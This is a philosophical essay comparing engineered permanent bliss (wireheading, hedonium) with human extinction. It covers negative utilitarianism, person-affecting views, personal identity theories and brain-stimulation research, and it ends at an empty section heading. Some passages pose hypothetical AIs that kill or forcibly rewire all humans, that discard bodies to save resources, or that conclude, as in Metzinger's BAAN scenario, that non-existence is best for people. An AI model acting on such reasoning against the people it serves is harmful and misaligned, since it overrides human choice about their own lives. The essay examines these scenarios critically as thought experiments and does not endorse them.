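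Draper accepts all four entries in the table but thinks a happy life and never existing are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Draper also points out that Benatar asks only what is better for the person, not whether the world is better with that person in it. Someone could therefore accept the whole table and still prefer a world of bliss for impersonal reasons, as Draper is inclined to do.

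### Pleasure as relief from craving

Benatar illustrates his asymmetry with two people. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy never falls ill and has no capacity for quick recovery. The capacity is good for Sick, but it doesn't make him better off than Healthy. Skott Brill objects that quick recovery is good only as a means, whereas pleasure is good in itself. The analogy would be much closer if pleasure were also a kind of remedy.

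Lukas Gloor (2017) develops roughly this theory from Buddhist and Epicurean ideas in *Tranquilism*. He defines a craving as a conscious need to change something about one's present experience, such as a smoker's longing for a cigarette or the wish to take off an uncomfortable shoe. A moment is as good as it can be for someone if and only if they have no craving, so the scale runs down from perfect and has no positive half. Intense pleasure is useful because it fills a person's attention and drives out cravings, but on this view someone absorbed in music or deep in meditation is doing just as well.

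Gloor then extends the theory to states without any experience. A person in dreamless sleep has no cravings, and neither does someone who was never born, so he counts these states among the best too. On his view, a person in ecstasy, a person dozing comfortably, Smart's contented stone and an empty world are all equally good, and nothing could be better. Engineers who doubled the ecstasy would therefore improve nothing, and if their electrodes left people longing for more stimulation, the result would be worse than an empty world.

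To make this plausible, he asks readers to imagine lying half asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning. They learn that if they get up and walk through the cold for a minute, they will have two hours of the most intense pleasure of their lives, but remember none of it. He thinks it would be perfectly fine to stay in bed. Many people would probably agree, but it can be fine to pass up something good, so this does not show that the two hours would be no better than staying in bed. Lying in a warm bed is also pleasant, so the example compares two pleasures rather than pleasure with the absence of experience.

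Gloor also considers the joy of holding one's newborn child. He says much of its appeal comes from its place in the parent's life, and would disappear if the experience rested on fake memories and trickery. The remaining appeal would be like that of pizza over potatoes when either would satisfy you completely. This argument relies on much the same reaction as Nozick's experience machine. It is more persuasive against engineered bliss than against ordinary joy, because engineered bliss lacks that context from the start.

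Socrethics, a website on ethics, describes a similar view about desires, on which satisfying a preference has no value except that it prevents frustration. Having no preferences is then as good as having all of them satisfied. On this theory, the woman whom a machine has rewired to want only her present sensation is no better off than if she were dead, because she would not be frustrated in either case.

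### Negative utilitarianism and Pearce's campaign for bliss

Negative utilitarians have a more direct argument that the two outcomes are equal. If only suffering counts, a world of perfect bliss is no better than an empty world, because neither contains any. Some of them accept that happiness is real but give it no weight. Knutsson doubts that positive well-being exists. When he examines his own experiences, including major accomplishments, he finds relief and sometimes excitement, but nothing he would place above neutral. He might call an afternoon at a spa pleasant, but he would mean only that it contained less discomfort than usual.

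The lexical version of negative utilitarianism gives happiness a small role. It ranks outcomes as a dictionary ranks words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If S is the total suffering in an outcome and H the total happiness, then A is better than B if

S(A) < S(B), or S(A) = S(B) and H(A) > H(B)

A future of painless bliss is then better than an empty world, because neither contains suffering and only the first contains happiness. But if the bliss future included a single headache, the empty world would be better, no matter how much happiness were added.

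David Pearce holds this version, and says in his 2025 interview with William Joy that he learned its name from Wikipedia. He thinks it would have been better if evolved life had never existed. He would also refuse to let one child suffer in a basement for a huge and joyful city, as in Ursula Le Guin's Omelas story. Yet he has spent three decades campaigning for a future of superhuman bliss.

He explains in Pearce and Joy that negative utilitarians want to abolish every unpleasant feeling, including boredom, disappointment and the faintest regret that life falls short of one's dreams, and that the surest way to do this is to make life wonderful. He would also have engineers build in genetic safeguards so that pain could never return. On ending all life instead, he says that the world has no "OFF switch", and that talk of world destruction drives away people who might support abolishing suffering.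 He thinks religious believers and secular doctors could both back a programme of painless, happy lives.

These are good reasons for someone with Pearce's views to campaign for bliss, but most of them do not show that bliss is better than extinction. Disappointment is a reason to improve the lives of people who exist, but an empty world has nobody to disappoint. The claim about the missing switch concerns what people can bring about rather than which outcome is better. Only the tie-breaking rule gives him a reason to prefer perfect bliss to nothing, and it applies only if the safeguards never fail.

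### People alive now and people not yet born

Person-affecting views rank bliss and nothing as equally good without giving suffering any priority. On these views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Failing to create a happy person is worse for no one, because that person never exists to miss out. The "prior existence" view that Singer describes has the same implication.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Torres calls a theory an "equivalence view" if it holds that extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in getting there. The philosopher Jan Narveson held such a view. He thought that nothing bad would have happened if everyone freely decided not to have children and humanity ended as a result. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns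 reaches a similar conclusion by asking which principles people could reasonably reject. She argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if extinction had no unwelcome effects on the people alive at the time.

On these views, the comparison between bliss and extinction depends on whether people already exist or would be created later. Suppose an AI could either kill all eight billion people tonight or keep them in bliss for the 40 years that each has left on average. If they would survive the change, bliss would give them 320 billion years of pleasure that they would lose by dying, so it may be far better for them. But any people the AI bred afterwards would add nothing. If the population stayed the same for a million years, there would be 8 quadrillion years of bliss. All of those years would count on the total view, but only one in 25,000 would count on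 a person-affecting view. They would all count on both views if the original eight billion lived for the whole million years.

Even the first half of this verdict depends on death being bad for the person who dies. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because it is never present while we exist. Torres notes that someone who agrees may see nothing bad in an instant, painless extinction that no one expects. Such a person would have no reason to think bliss is better for anyone than extinction.

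Person-affecting views also have different implications at different times. Before the AI breeds its first generation, it makes no difference on these views whether that generation lives in bliss or never exists. Once those people are born, they have something to lose, so killing them would be terrible. A defender can accept this, since parents think about children in much the same way. But it means that how good the bliss future is depends on who is alive when someone asks.

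Misery is a bigger problem for this view. If creating blissful people is neutral because they would otherwise not have existed, then creating people who spend their lives in agony seems to be neutral for the same reason, which hardly anyone believes. One solution is to say that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. But Bykvist and Campbell (2020) explain in *Persson's merely possible persons* that this seems to require that things can be better or worse for someone in a world where that person doesn't exist. Ingmar Persson defends this claim, and Bykvist and Campbell argue that his defence fails. If it succeeded, blissful lives would count as benefits, and bliss would be better than nothing. The other solution is an asymmetry like Benatar's, on which misery counts against creating people but happiness doesn't count in favour. Perfect bliss would still be no better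 than nothing, but one miserable life among billions of later ones would count against the future, and the happiness of the others could not offset it.

### An AI that prefers non-existence for us

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a benevolent machine that knows more about minds than any scientist. (Anti-natalism is the view that people should not have children.) Unlike the machine in *Superintelligence*, which took "make us happy" too literally, this one understands human values better than people do. It finds that conscious creatures on Earth suffer far more than they notice and hardly ever achieve even a neutral balance over their lives. It also finds that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks, and that people implicitly care more about reducing suffering than about adding joy. Since "no entity can suffer from its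 own non-existence", it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on this planet.

Metzinger expects that people would reject this and go to war with the machine. He blames what he calls existence bias. Evolution has made us do almost anything to stay alive, whether or not it is good for us, so we are poor judges of the question. He stresses that the scenario is not a prediction.

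The machine's argument is about life as it is now, and Metzinger says its premise about suffering might be false or become false. In an alternative he calls Scenario 2, the AI changes the human brain so that lives have a positive balance, or leads people beyond pleasure and pain. Wild animals would still suffer, but the case for human non-existence would lose its main support. The only remaining point would be that the unborn don't suffer from not existing, which shows that an empty world is bad for nobody, but not that bliss is no better.

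The idea of existence bias is useful when comparing bliss with extinction, because people's dread of extinction may be a product of evolution. But evolution also gave people their horror of pain, so an unbiased judge might discount both. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor doubts there is a neutral way to build a machine that could be such a judge. Programmers would have to decide what they meant by "ethics" before the machine could investigate it. If it inferred people's values from their choices, it could never conclude that they were biased towards existence. If it worked out what wiser versions of people would want, the answer would depend on how the programmers defined "wiser". Gloor also thinks a machine that considered only suffering and happiness would overlook people's goals and what gives their lives meaning.

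### One twinge of pain

Engineers could hardly guarantee that nothing would go wrong in billions of years. If *p* is the chance that someone in the bliss future suffers, and *s* is the average amount of suffering if that happens, the expected suffering is *p* × *s*. This is more than zero unless *p* is exactly zero, while the expected suffering in an empty world is zero. A negative utilitarian would then prefer extinction instead of ranking the two futures equally. So would a lexical negative utilitarian, for whom expected happiness matters only when expected suffering is equal.

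Many philosophers think this refutes negative utilitarianism. Knutsson traces the argument to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own theory, and to R. N. Smart, who published an English version in 1958. In the sharpest version Knutsson discusses, Paradise with Suffering, the world has become a paradise but would still contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief. Someone can kill everyone instantly and painlessly, and negative utilitarianism implies that they should.

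Defenders often reply that they do not favour killing anyone. According to Torres, most people who think human extinction would be an improvement reject violent ways of bringing it about. Benatar, for example, accepts a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, but not a "killing-extinction". Matti Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, revises negative utilitarianism to concern people's needs and not just their suffering, so as to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. These positions are much less alarming, but someone who rejects killing may still have to say that an empty world would be better than a paradise with one headache in it.

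Gloor replies that tranquilism is a theory of experience, not a complete morality. It implies that an empty world is in one sense better than a world with many happy people and a few who suffer, but the goals of people who already exist, and the value of cooperating with them, can outweigh that. In his answer to Metzinger, he urges people who give priority to suffering to support a utopia that almost everyone would welcome, even if it contains a little pain. He thinks it would be very uncooperative to object if others want to go rock climbing and feel a moment of fear. He compares complaining about traces of suffering in utopia to complaining about the colour of a new car the day after surviving a crash in the old one. The advice is sensible because the likely alternatives include futures with astronomical suffering. But it gives no reason to create blissful people on an empty planet, where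 nobody has any goals to respect, and Gloor suggests that creating new happy beings is never valuable in itself.

Another reply is that real human extinction would not end all suffering. Knutsson points out that if only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering and might take over the land people had used, with nobody left to help them. *p* × *s* should then be compared with all the suffering that would continue without us, and a bliss civilisation that looked after animals could easily be the better outcome. But this reply works only when bliss is compared with human extinction as it might really happen, not with a world that has no sentient beings.

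Critics sometimes add that few philosophers accept negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian* disputes this, citing Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who have described themselves as members of "the negative utilitarian family". Knutsson lists the same two philosophers among those who have endorsed the world destruction argument against negative utilitarianism. Evidently one can give suffering extra weight and still find it absurd that a single headache could outweigh a paradise.

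### How pleasure seems to those who feel it

The simplest objection to all these views is that pleasure seems good when you feel it. Someone in great pleasure seems to have something more than a sleeper's freedom from trouble. Pearce mentions starving rats that would cross an electrified grid to stimulate their own brains but not to reach food. If animals accept pain to get pleasure, it is natural to think they gain something from the pleasure.

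Gloor can say that the rats crossed the grid because of craving, so the crossing shows how bad craving is, not how good pleasure is. But craving cannot explain every case. Suppose a patient who feels perfectly calm can spend the next hour under a general anaesthetic or in bliss, with no after-effects. Choosing the bliss would not seem like a matter of taste, as choosing pizza over potatoes might. Gloor allows that people may decide on reflection to value pleasure for its own sake, and denies only that those who don't are making a mistake. He also concedes that introspection may not lead everyone to the same view. Knutsson thinks that people who report positive experiences have chosen to label their experiences differently, and he does not insist that they are introspecting badly. He thinks the dispute may come down to fundamental judgements.

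If so, most people have little reason to adopt his labels. Their own experience is their best evidence of what pleasure is like, and on that evidence a moment of bliss has something that a moment of unconsciousness lacks. This counts heavily against tranquilism as an account of the value of experiences.

It does not refute Benatar or Narveson, who can agree that bliss is wonderful for whoever feels it. People learn from feeling pleasure that it is good to have, but not that someone should exist to have it. A hedonist has to add that second claim to rank a world of newly created blissful people above an empty one, and must then accept that every lifeless planet is a missed opportunity.

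## Whether the person survives the change

On a person-affecting view, permanent bliss could be far better than death for everyone now alive, but only if they would still be there to enjoy it. Nozick doubted that they would. He wrote that someone who had been in the tank for a long time would be "an indeterminate blob". There would be no answer to whether he was courageous, kind or witty, because "there's no way he is". Nozick therefore called plugging in a kind of suicide. Pearce similarly feels that the undifferentiated bliss of hedonium "wouldn't be me". Other opponents of wireheading say that a woman who walks into a room, never comes out and never affects anything outside it again might as well have died at the door.

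These remarks could mean any of three things. The woman may have ceased to exist, so that someone or something else feels the pleasure. She may still exist but no longer have a character. Or she may still exist and keep her character but have lost whatever gave her a reason to want to go on living. She gets nothing from the pleasure only in the first case. In the other two she is enjoying herself, and the question is how much that is worth to her.

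People can be completely cut off from the world and still have good or bad experiences. If the machine in the room caused agony instead of pleasure, the argument about the room would still imply that the woman entering had nothing to fear because she would soon be as good as dead, and nobody would tell her that.

Nozick's argument is about character, and people can lose their characters without dying. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) gives the example of someone who expects marriage to change him so much that he will no longer be the same person, which does not mean that marriage will kill him. The man in the tank probably still has a character, too. People stay brave or kind while they are asleep, because bravery and kindness are partly dispositions to act in certain ways when the occasion arises. If the man came out of the tank to choose his next experiences and immediately asked after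 his wife, that would show that he had been loving all along. Permanent bliss is a greater threat to character, because dispositions that people never use may wither, and engineers might remove them to keep the pleasure steady.

### From a better mood to hedonium

Take the woman who wants to finish her book and raise her daughter, and suppose that engineers change her in stages:

1. They raise her mood, as in Pearce's gradients of bliss. She goes on writing and looking after her daughter, and enjoys both far more.
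2. They make her constantly euphoric. She remembers her whole life and keeps her beliefs, but hardly ever feels a need to act.
3. They erase her memories and plans. Some of her temperament and general knowledge may remain.
4. They remove everything except pleasure, so that her living brain feels a single, unvarying bliss.
5. They break down her body and turn the matter into hedonium.

Philosophers disagree about which changes a person can survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century think that people survive through some kind of psychological continuity. Parfit's version starts from direct connections between a person's mental states at different times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention, or keeping a belief or character trait. He counts a person as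 strongly connected from one day to the next if there are at least half as many of these connections as in nearly every actual life. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connections, so an old man can be the same person as a boy whose experiences he has almost entirely forgotten.

On this theory, the woman survives the improvement in her mood. She probably survives constant euphoria too, because her memories and beliefs carry over from day to day. Whether she survives losing her memories and plans is less clear. Parfit thinks a person can survive complete amnesia if other kinds of continuity hold, so the answer depends largely on how much of her temperament and knowledge remains. Nothing carries over into undifferentiated pleasure. The pleasure does not link her to her past, because electrodes cause it rather than her earlier mental states. If she asked for the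 electrodes, her decision links her to what follows, but Parfit says a single connection is not enough.

Making the change slowly would not obviously save her. Suppose that 1,000 connections normally link one day to the next, and that engineers remove 1 per cent of the remaining ones every day. After *n* days she has

1,000 × 0.99ⁿ

connections left. The number falls below 500 on the 69th day, and Parfit's rule then no longer guarantees her survival. Yet nothing special happens on that day. Parfit accepts that there may be no fact about exactly when she stops existing, and that "Am I about to die?" does not always have a yes-or-no answer. In an earlier paper, Parfit (1973) wrote that identity over time is all-or-nothing only in its logic, and that "in its nature it has degrees".

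On a narrow version of the theory, it also matters whether she wanted the change. This version requires psychological continuity to have its normal causes, and Parfit says radical, unwanted changes produced by tampering with the brain would break continuity of character. If an AI wired her up by force, she might therefore lose more of herself than if she had volunteered for the same operation. Parfit thinks this makes little practical difference, because he considers continuity just as valuable whatever causes it.

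Animalists, such as the philosopher Eric Olson, think that each of us is a living organism. On most versions of this view, an organism can go on existing whatever happens to its mind, even in a permanent vegetative state, so the woman survives until the engineers break down her body. John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times, and a brain that felt only undifferentiated pleasure would not meet that definition. But an animalist can say that she could stop being a person without ceasing to exist, just as someone can stop being a student.

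The main argument for animalism is that healthy human organisms seem able to think, so if the woman were something other than the organism at her desk, two beings would be thinking her thoughts. The main argument against it is that if surgeons moved her brain into another body, most people would expect her to go with it. Animalists generally have to say that she would stay behind with an empty head. In their defence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient with a fatal tumour. Surgeons replace the patient's brain with a healthy one, which destroys the patient's memories, plans and preferences. It is not obvious that the patient has died, and the operation may have saved the patient's life, "though at great cost". Animalists could say the same about the woman in undifferentiated bliss.

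Schechtman (2011) explains in *Personal identity* that narrative theories define the unity of a person's life as the unity of a story. In her own early version, people make themselves persons by understanding their lives as unfolding stories in which the past explains the present and leads to the future. Better moods leave the woman's story intact. Under constant euphoria, she remembers the story but adds hardly any events to it, so a narrative theorist might say that it has ended, even though she can still tell it. If she loses her memory, she no longer has a story to tell.

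This is a demanding standard. Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, objects that Schechtman's view denies full personhood to many people with psychiatric disabilities. Schechtman's later work no longer requires people to be able to tell their own stories. The interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative* describes her comparison of identity to a piece of music, whose unity unfolds over time. She also gives weight to how other people treat someone. A daughter who visits her mother and talks about old times might help sustain her mother's identity, but if everyone were in bliss, nobody would make such visits.

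Minimalist theories require much less. Schechtman (2017), in *Personal identity*, describes them as basing identity on the continuation of "bare sentience". On such a theory, the woman would survive even if she felt only undifferentiated pleasure, because the stream of feeling would be continuous.

The theories would disagree further if an AI tried to save resources. It might discard people's bodies and keep only their brains in tanks. Most animalists would have to call this death, although a few think the organism would survive, reduced to its brain. Or the AI might destroy each person and build a blissful replica from new matter, with the person's memories intact. Parfit argues that this would be about as good as ordinary survival. The philosopher Jeff McMahan disagrees, saying in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* that he would have no self-interested reason to care about the future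 if a replica were going to replace him.

### Caring about a future self

Parfit thinks even a correct theory of survival would not settle what we have reason to care about. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of your brain into a different body. If only one half had survived, the person who woke up would apparently have been you. But two people wake up, and you cannot be both of them. Parfit concludes that you no longer exist, yet have lost hardly anything that matters, since what happens to you is much like surviving twice. He thinks what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, with or without identity.

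McMahan accepts that identity is not what matters, but thinks the relations that do matter depend on the continuing activity of the same brain. *Identity, the badness of death, and a life-processes basis* describes his view as having two levels. On the first, a person exists for as long as their brain can generate consciousness. On the second, the badness of their death depends on how closely they would have been linked to their own future. It argues that these levels fit together badly and leave it unclear what ultimately makes death bad. The distinction is still useful for engineered bliss, because the woman might still exist in undifferentiated pleasure but have almost no interest now in reaching that state.

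| Stage | Psychological continuity | Animalism | Early narrative theory | McMahan's theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised mood | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives, with a strong interest in the future |
| Constant euphoria, memory intact | Probably survives | Survives | Doubtful | Survives, with a fairly strong interest |
| Euphoria without memory or plans | Unclear | Survives | Does not survive | Survives, with a weak interest |
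| Undifferentiated pleasure | Does not survive | Survives | Does not survive | Survives, with little or no interest |
| Hedonium | Does not survive | Does not survive | Does not survive | Does not survive |

For McMahan, the strength of a person's present interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how strongly they are linked to themselves at the time they would receive it. He gives no formula, but the simplest would multiply the two. Suppose that an ordinary year is worth 50 and a year of bliss is worth 100. After the engineers erase the woman's mind, the link between her present self and the first year of bliss might have a strength of 0.01, where 1 is her link to an ordinary year soon to come. If the link halves every year, her present interest in an endless future of bliss is

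100 × (0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + …) = 100 × 0.02 = 2

On these invented figures, an eternity of bliss is worth about as much to her as two weeks of ordinary life, so she should prefer a month of ordinary life followed by death. But she should still prefer the bliss to dying at once, because weak links make a good future less valuable to her without making it worse than nothing.

McMahan thinks that pain is different. He imagines a process that erases all his memories, beliefs and desires while his brain remains conscious. He thinks that if he knew someone would torture his body immediately afterwards, it would be rational to fear the torture. But continuity of consciousness alone would, in his view, give him much less reason, if any, to look forward to benefits, especially distant ones. If he is right, the engineers are offering the woman a bad gamble. She would have reason to dread the agony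 if the electrodes failed and caused it straight away, but almost nothing to look forward to if they worked. She could reasonably choose death over a small risk of agony, even if she thought there was nothing bad about bliss.

If bare continuity justifies fear, it is hard to see why it should not also justify hope. In *The Self and the Future* (1970), the British philosopher Bernard Williams also imagined learning that he would be tortured after someone replaced his memories with another person's. The replacement did not seem to him a reason to stop being afraid. If the woman is the one who would feel the torture, she is presumably also the one who would feel the bliss. McMahan does think that personal interests matter more when benefits are at stake than when suffering is, but a hedonist who treats pleasure and pain as two ends of one scale has little reason to agree.

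### A reason to go on

Williams thought continuing to exist was not enough to make the future worth wanting. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), he discussed a character in a Karel Čapek play who has taken an elixir and lived for three hundred years at the age of 42. Everything bores her, and she finally refuses another dose and dies. Williams concluded that eternal life could appeal to him only if he would clearly be the one living it and if his future state were suitably related to his present aims.

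Williams distinguished desires that are conditional on being alive from categorical desires, which are not. If the woman is going to live, she wants to be free of pain, but death would free her from pain too, so this desire gives her no reason to stay alive. Her desire to see her daughter grow up is categorical. It does not depend on assuming that she will be alive, and it gives her a reason to stay alive.

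Engineered bliss would cure a person's boredom, but it could also remove her categorical desires, the ones that made her want to avoid death. In constant euphoria she might keep some of them, perhaps without feeling any urgency. Once her plans were gone, none of these desires would be left. Engineers could give her a powerful desire for her present sensation to continue, which might count as a new categorical desire. It would give her a reason to go on living after the change, but no reason to want the change beforehand.

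This explains how someone could survive and feel wonderful, yet have had little reason to look forward to it. It does not show that the pleasure is worthless to her once she has it. A dog has no life's work to complete, but most owners think an early death deprives a healthy dog of something good. Wanting more pleasure may also be a good reason to live, as when a dying man wants one more summer simply because he enjoys summers.

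### Margo

Doctors and families sometimes face a similar question about people with dementia. In 1991 a medical student named Andrew Firlik described his visits to Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease. She never used his name, and although she liked reading, her place in the book jumped from day to day. He called her one of the happiest people he had ever known.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He asked readers to suppose that she had signed a document, while well, refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a piece of music, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Someone may think that years of cheerful confusion would spoil the life she has tried to lead. Dworkin thought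 Margo could no longer form judgements about her critical interests, so her earlier ones still had authority. He concluded that respecting her meant letting her die, even though she was enjoying herself.

Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubted that most people care about the overall shape of their lives as much as Dworkin supposed. Healthy people who sign such documents may also know little about what dementia is like, and they cannot change their minds later, once they have experienced it. Dresser thought that doctors should pay attention to the patient in front of them, who still enjoys her life.

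If Dworkin is right, a woman who dreads permanent bliss could sign a similar document, and it might be better for her if someone let her die. But this argument depends on her surviving the change. Thornton, in *Narrative identity and dementia*, says it seems obvious that dementia harms people partly by undermining their identity. If it undermined Margo's identity so completely that she no longer existed, the document would be someone else's and would have no more authority over the contented patient than a dead stranger's wishes. Dworkin can avoid this problem by assuming that Margo remains the same person, but then the pleasure is hers too, and he has to argue that her critical interests outweigh it.

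People who object to wireheading on behalf of the earlier self face the same choice. If they say the person has survived and her earlier wishes still count, they have to weigh those wishes against her present happiness. If they say bliss has killed her, they can mourn her, but they cannot say that ending the life of whoever replaced her would carry out her wishes about her own life.

Margo was also much closer to her former self than someone in undifferentiated pleasure would be. She still had preferences and favourite activities, and she could enjoy a visitor's company. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things even when they can't remember their lives or plan ahead, and that their present values deserve respect. A brain that felt only pleasure would have no values to respect, so Dresser's reply would depend entirely on how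 the pleasure felt.

### Experience without a sense of self

Some people who take large doses of psychedelic drugs report that the boundary between themselves and the world disappears, or that they no longer feel like anyone in particular. Experienced meditators describe being aware without having thoughts about themselves. If these reports are accurate, experience can continue without the normal sense of self, and a bliss future could contain vivid experiences without anyone in it feeling like a particular person.

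Pleasure does not have to dissolve the sense of self. Matthew Nour and colleagues (2016) surveyed 691 people about their experiences with psychedelics, cocaine and alcohol. Psychedelics were more closely associated with a dissolving sense of self than cocaine or alcohol were, while cocaine was associated with an inflated one. Cocaine is a better comparison with stimulation of the reward system than psychedelics are, because much of its effect comes from that system. The finding suggests that constant euphoria might strengthen someone's sense of self. Engineers who wanted to remove the self, perhaps to save resources, might therefore have to do so deliberately.

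A sense of self is also different from a self. People who report these states usually recover within minutes or hours, recognise their families and go back to work. Most of their beliefs, memories and habits were evidently still in their brains, so on Parfit's theory they survived the experience as people survive dreamless sleep. They also remembered enough to describe it, which made it part of someone's life. Nobody would return from permanent self-loss to remember it. Nozick similarly thought that a short visit to the experience machine might be acceptable or even useful, unlike spending the rest of one's life there. People's willingness to lose their sense of self for an evening is therefore weak evidence that they would lose little if the change were permanent.

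Reports of self-loss are also limited because people give them afterwards, in ordinary language, and may have forgotten whatever sense of self remained. Some philosophers think that every experience includes at least a faint awareness that it is one's own. If so, the meditators lost their thoughts about themselves but kept this basic awareness, and a blissful brain would have it too.

### Pleasure without lives

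Hedonium raises the question of whether pleasure needs anyone to feel it. The eighteenth-century writer Georg Lichtenberg objected that Descartes was entitled to claim only that thinking was going on, not that a separate thing was doing the thinking. Parfit agrees that we could describe a series of experiences, and the connections between them, without saying that anyone has them. He still thinks people exist, but compares their existence to that of nations. France exists, but its existence just involves its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory.

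On this account, hedonium might contain pleasures but no people, because each moment of pleasure could occur without remembering the last or anticipating the next. Someone who thinks that an experience must have a subject can reply that each moment has one, even if that subject exists only for that moment. Both sides can accept that there is pleasure but disagree about whether it benefits anyone, or benefits them for long enough to amount to a life.

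The total view adds up the well-being of individuals, so it needs some way to count them. If a million moments of pleasure are worth 1 each, the sum is a million whether they belong to one lasting subject or to a million brief ones. Counting becomes harder if minds overlap. If a thousand digital minds share one physical process that produces a single pleasure worth 1, counting each subject separately gives a total of 1,000, while counting each experience gives 1. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value* includes among its open questions how to weigh numbers of subjects against numbers of experiences, and which moral interests depend on personal identity, particularly for digital minds that might merge, or remember and forget far more than humans can.

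For a hedonist who wants as much pleasure as possible, the best future might contain no happy lives, though utilitarians often describe the best future as one with an enormous number of them. Much of what makes up a happy life may be an inefficient way to produce pleasure. An engineer might simulate the moment when an athlete wins a race, without the training or the race, and repeat it for ever. Friendship could also take a lot of computation. If a thousand simulated people all knew one another, the system would have to keep track of 499,500 relationships, which it could avoid by isolating them.

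Perhaps only beings with memories, plans and changing beliefs can feel pleasure. Maximising pleasure would then require something more like a life. But anyone who finds this reassuring probably values lives as well as pleasure. A strict hedonist would be just as satisfied with a single moment on a loop if that were the best way to produce pleasure. One could avoid the problem by saying that pleasure has value only as part of a life. This would make hedonium worthless, but it would also abandon the simple hedonist claim that pleasure is good wherever it occurs.

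### If nobody survives

Suppose that selves do dissolve in permanent bliss. The bliss future then consists of everyone's death and the creation of something else that feels good. Let *D* be the loss involved in everyone's death, and *P* the value of the pleasure afterwards. Compared with everyone living on as before,

bliss = *P* − *D*

extinction = −*D*

The difference between the two is *P*. If wireheading is death, everyone has died in both cases, so this claim cannot by itself make bliss worse than extinction. It only removes one reason to think bliss is better, which is that the people now alive would enjoy it. The ranking then depends on whether creating new pleasure makes the world better.

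For a hedonist who accepts the total view, pleasure counts whoever feels it, so the disappearance of the original people makes no difference to how bliss compares with extinction. On a person-affecting view, the comparison depends heavily on the theory of identity, which determines whether the people who already exist survive the change. The pleasure counts if it goes to them, but if it goes only to new beings it is worth nothing, and bliss and extinction are then equally good.

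McMahan takes a position between these two. He thinks there are reasons to create good lives, but they are sometimes weaker than the reasons to benefit people who already exist. In his example, you can either save a 60-year-old stranger, who will then live to 80, or cause a person who will live to 80 to exist instead of a different person who would die at 60. Both acts add twenty years of good life, but most people would think it more important to save the stranger, because the extra years would benefit him. Parfit's No-Difference View, on which it does not matter whether a benefit makes things better for anyone in particular, implies that the two acts are equally important.

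If survival is a matter of degree, a rough formula can combine these views. Let *r* be how strongly the people now alive are linked to those in bliss, from 0 to 1, and let *w* be the weight of creating pleasure compared with giving it to someone who already exists. If the pleasure would be worth *P* to people who fully survived, its value is

*P* × [*r* + (1 − *r*)*w*]

When *w* is 1, as on the No-Difference View, *r* cancels out. When *w* is 0, the value is *rP*. If *P* is the 320 billion years of bliss that the people now alive could have, and *r* is 0.1, the bliss is worth 32 billion years if creation counts for nothing, 176 billion if it counts for half, and 320 billion if it counts equally. If *r* and *w* are both 0, the bliss is worth nothing.

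The formula leaves out any wrong done in bringing about the future and any unfelt evils in the blissful lives. But the claim that nobody survives makes some objections based on unfelt evils harder to defend. If the woman no longer exists, she is not living in a degraded state, and the being that took her place never had a book to finish or a daughter to raise.

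## Whether lasting, total pleasure is possible in a human brain

The comparison with extinction depends on whether engineers could make people feel intense pleasure for the rest of their lives. Philosophers on both sides of the debate usually take for granted that they could, but the evidence is weaker than they tend to assume. If the electrodes left people desperate for more stimulation but gave them no enjoyment, a hedonist would have no reason to prefer a wireheaded future to an empty world. If the craving were distressing, the hedonist should prefer the empty world. This argument doesn't rely on dignity, achievement or evils that people don't feel.

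### Rats at the lever

The idea that the brain has a pleasure centre began with a chance observation at McGill University. The psychologist James Olds was giving a rat quarter-second pulses of current through an electrode in its brain while it wandered an open field. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last pulse.

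Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported a more careful test, which NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes. They put each rat in a box with a large lever. For three hours, every press sent current into the rat's brain, and then for half an hour the lever did nothing. They measured the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once, and counted the stimulation as rewarding if that share was higher while the lever worked and punishing if it was lower. They found rewarding, punishing and neutral sites. The strongest effects came from the septal area, near the middle of the brain, where they thought the reward might control an animal's behaviour more completely than any other used in experiments.

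The best-known rates of lever pressing come from Olds's later work. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain* cites Olds's 1956 article as reporting that rats pressed up to 5,000 times an hour, more than once a second, and that some continued for 24 hours without rest.

The number of times a rat presses a lever for a pulse of electrical brain stimulation measures how hard it will work to get another. Olds and Milner had no separate way to tell whether the rats enjoyed the stimulation.

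### Patients with electrodes

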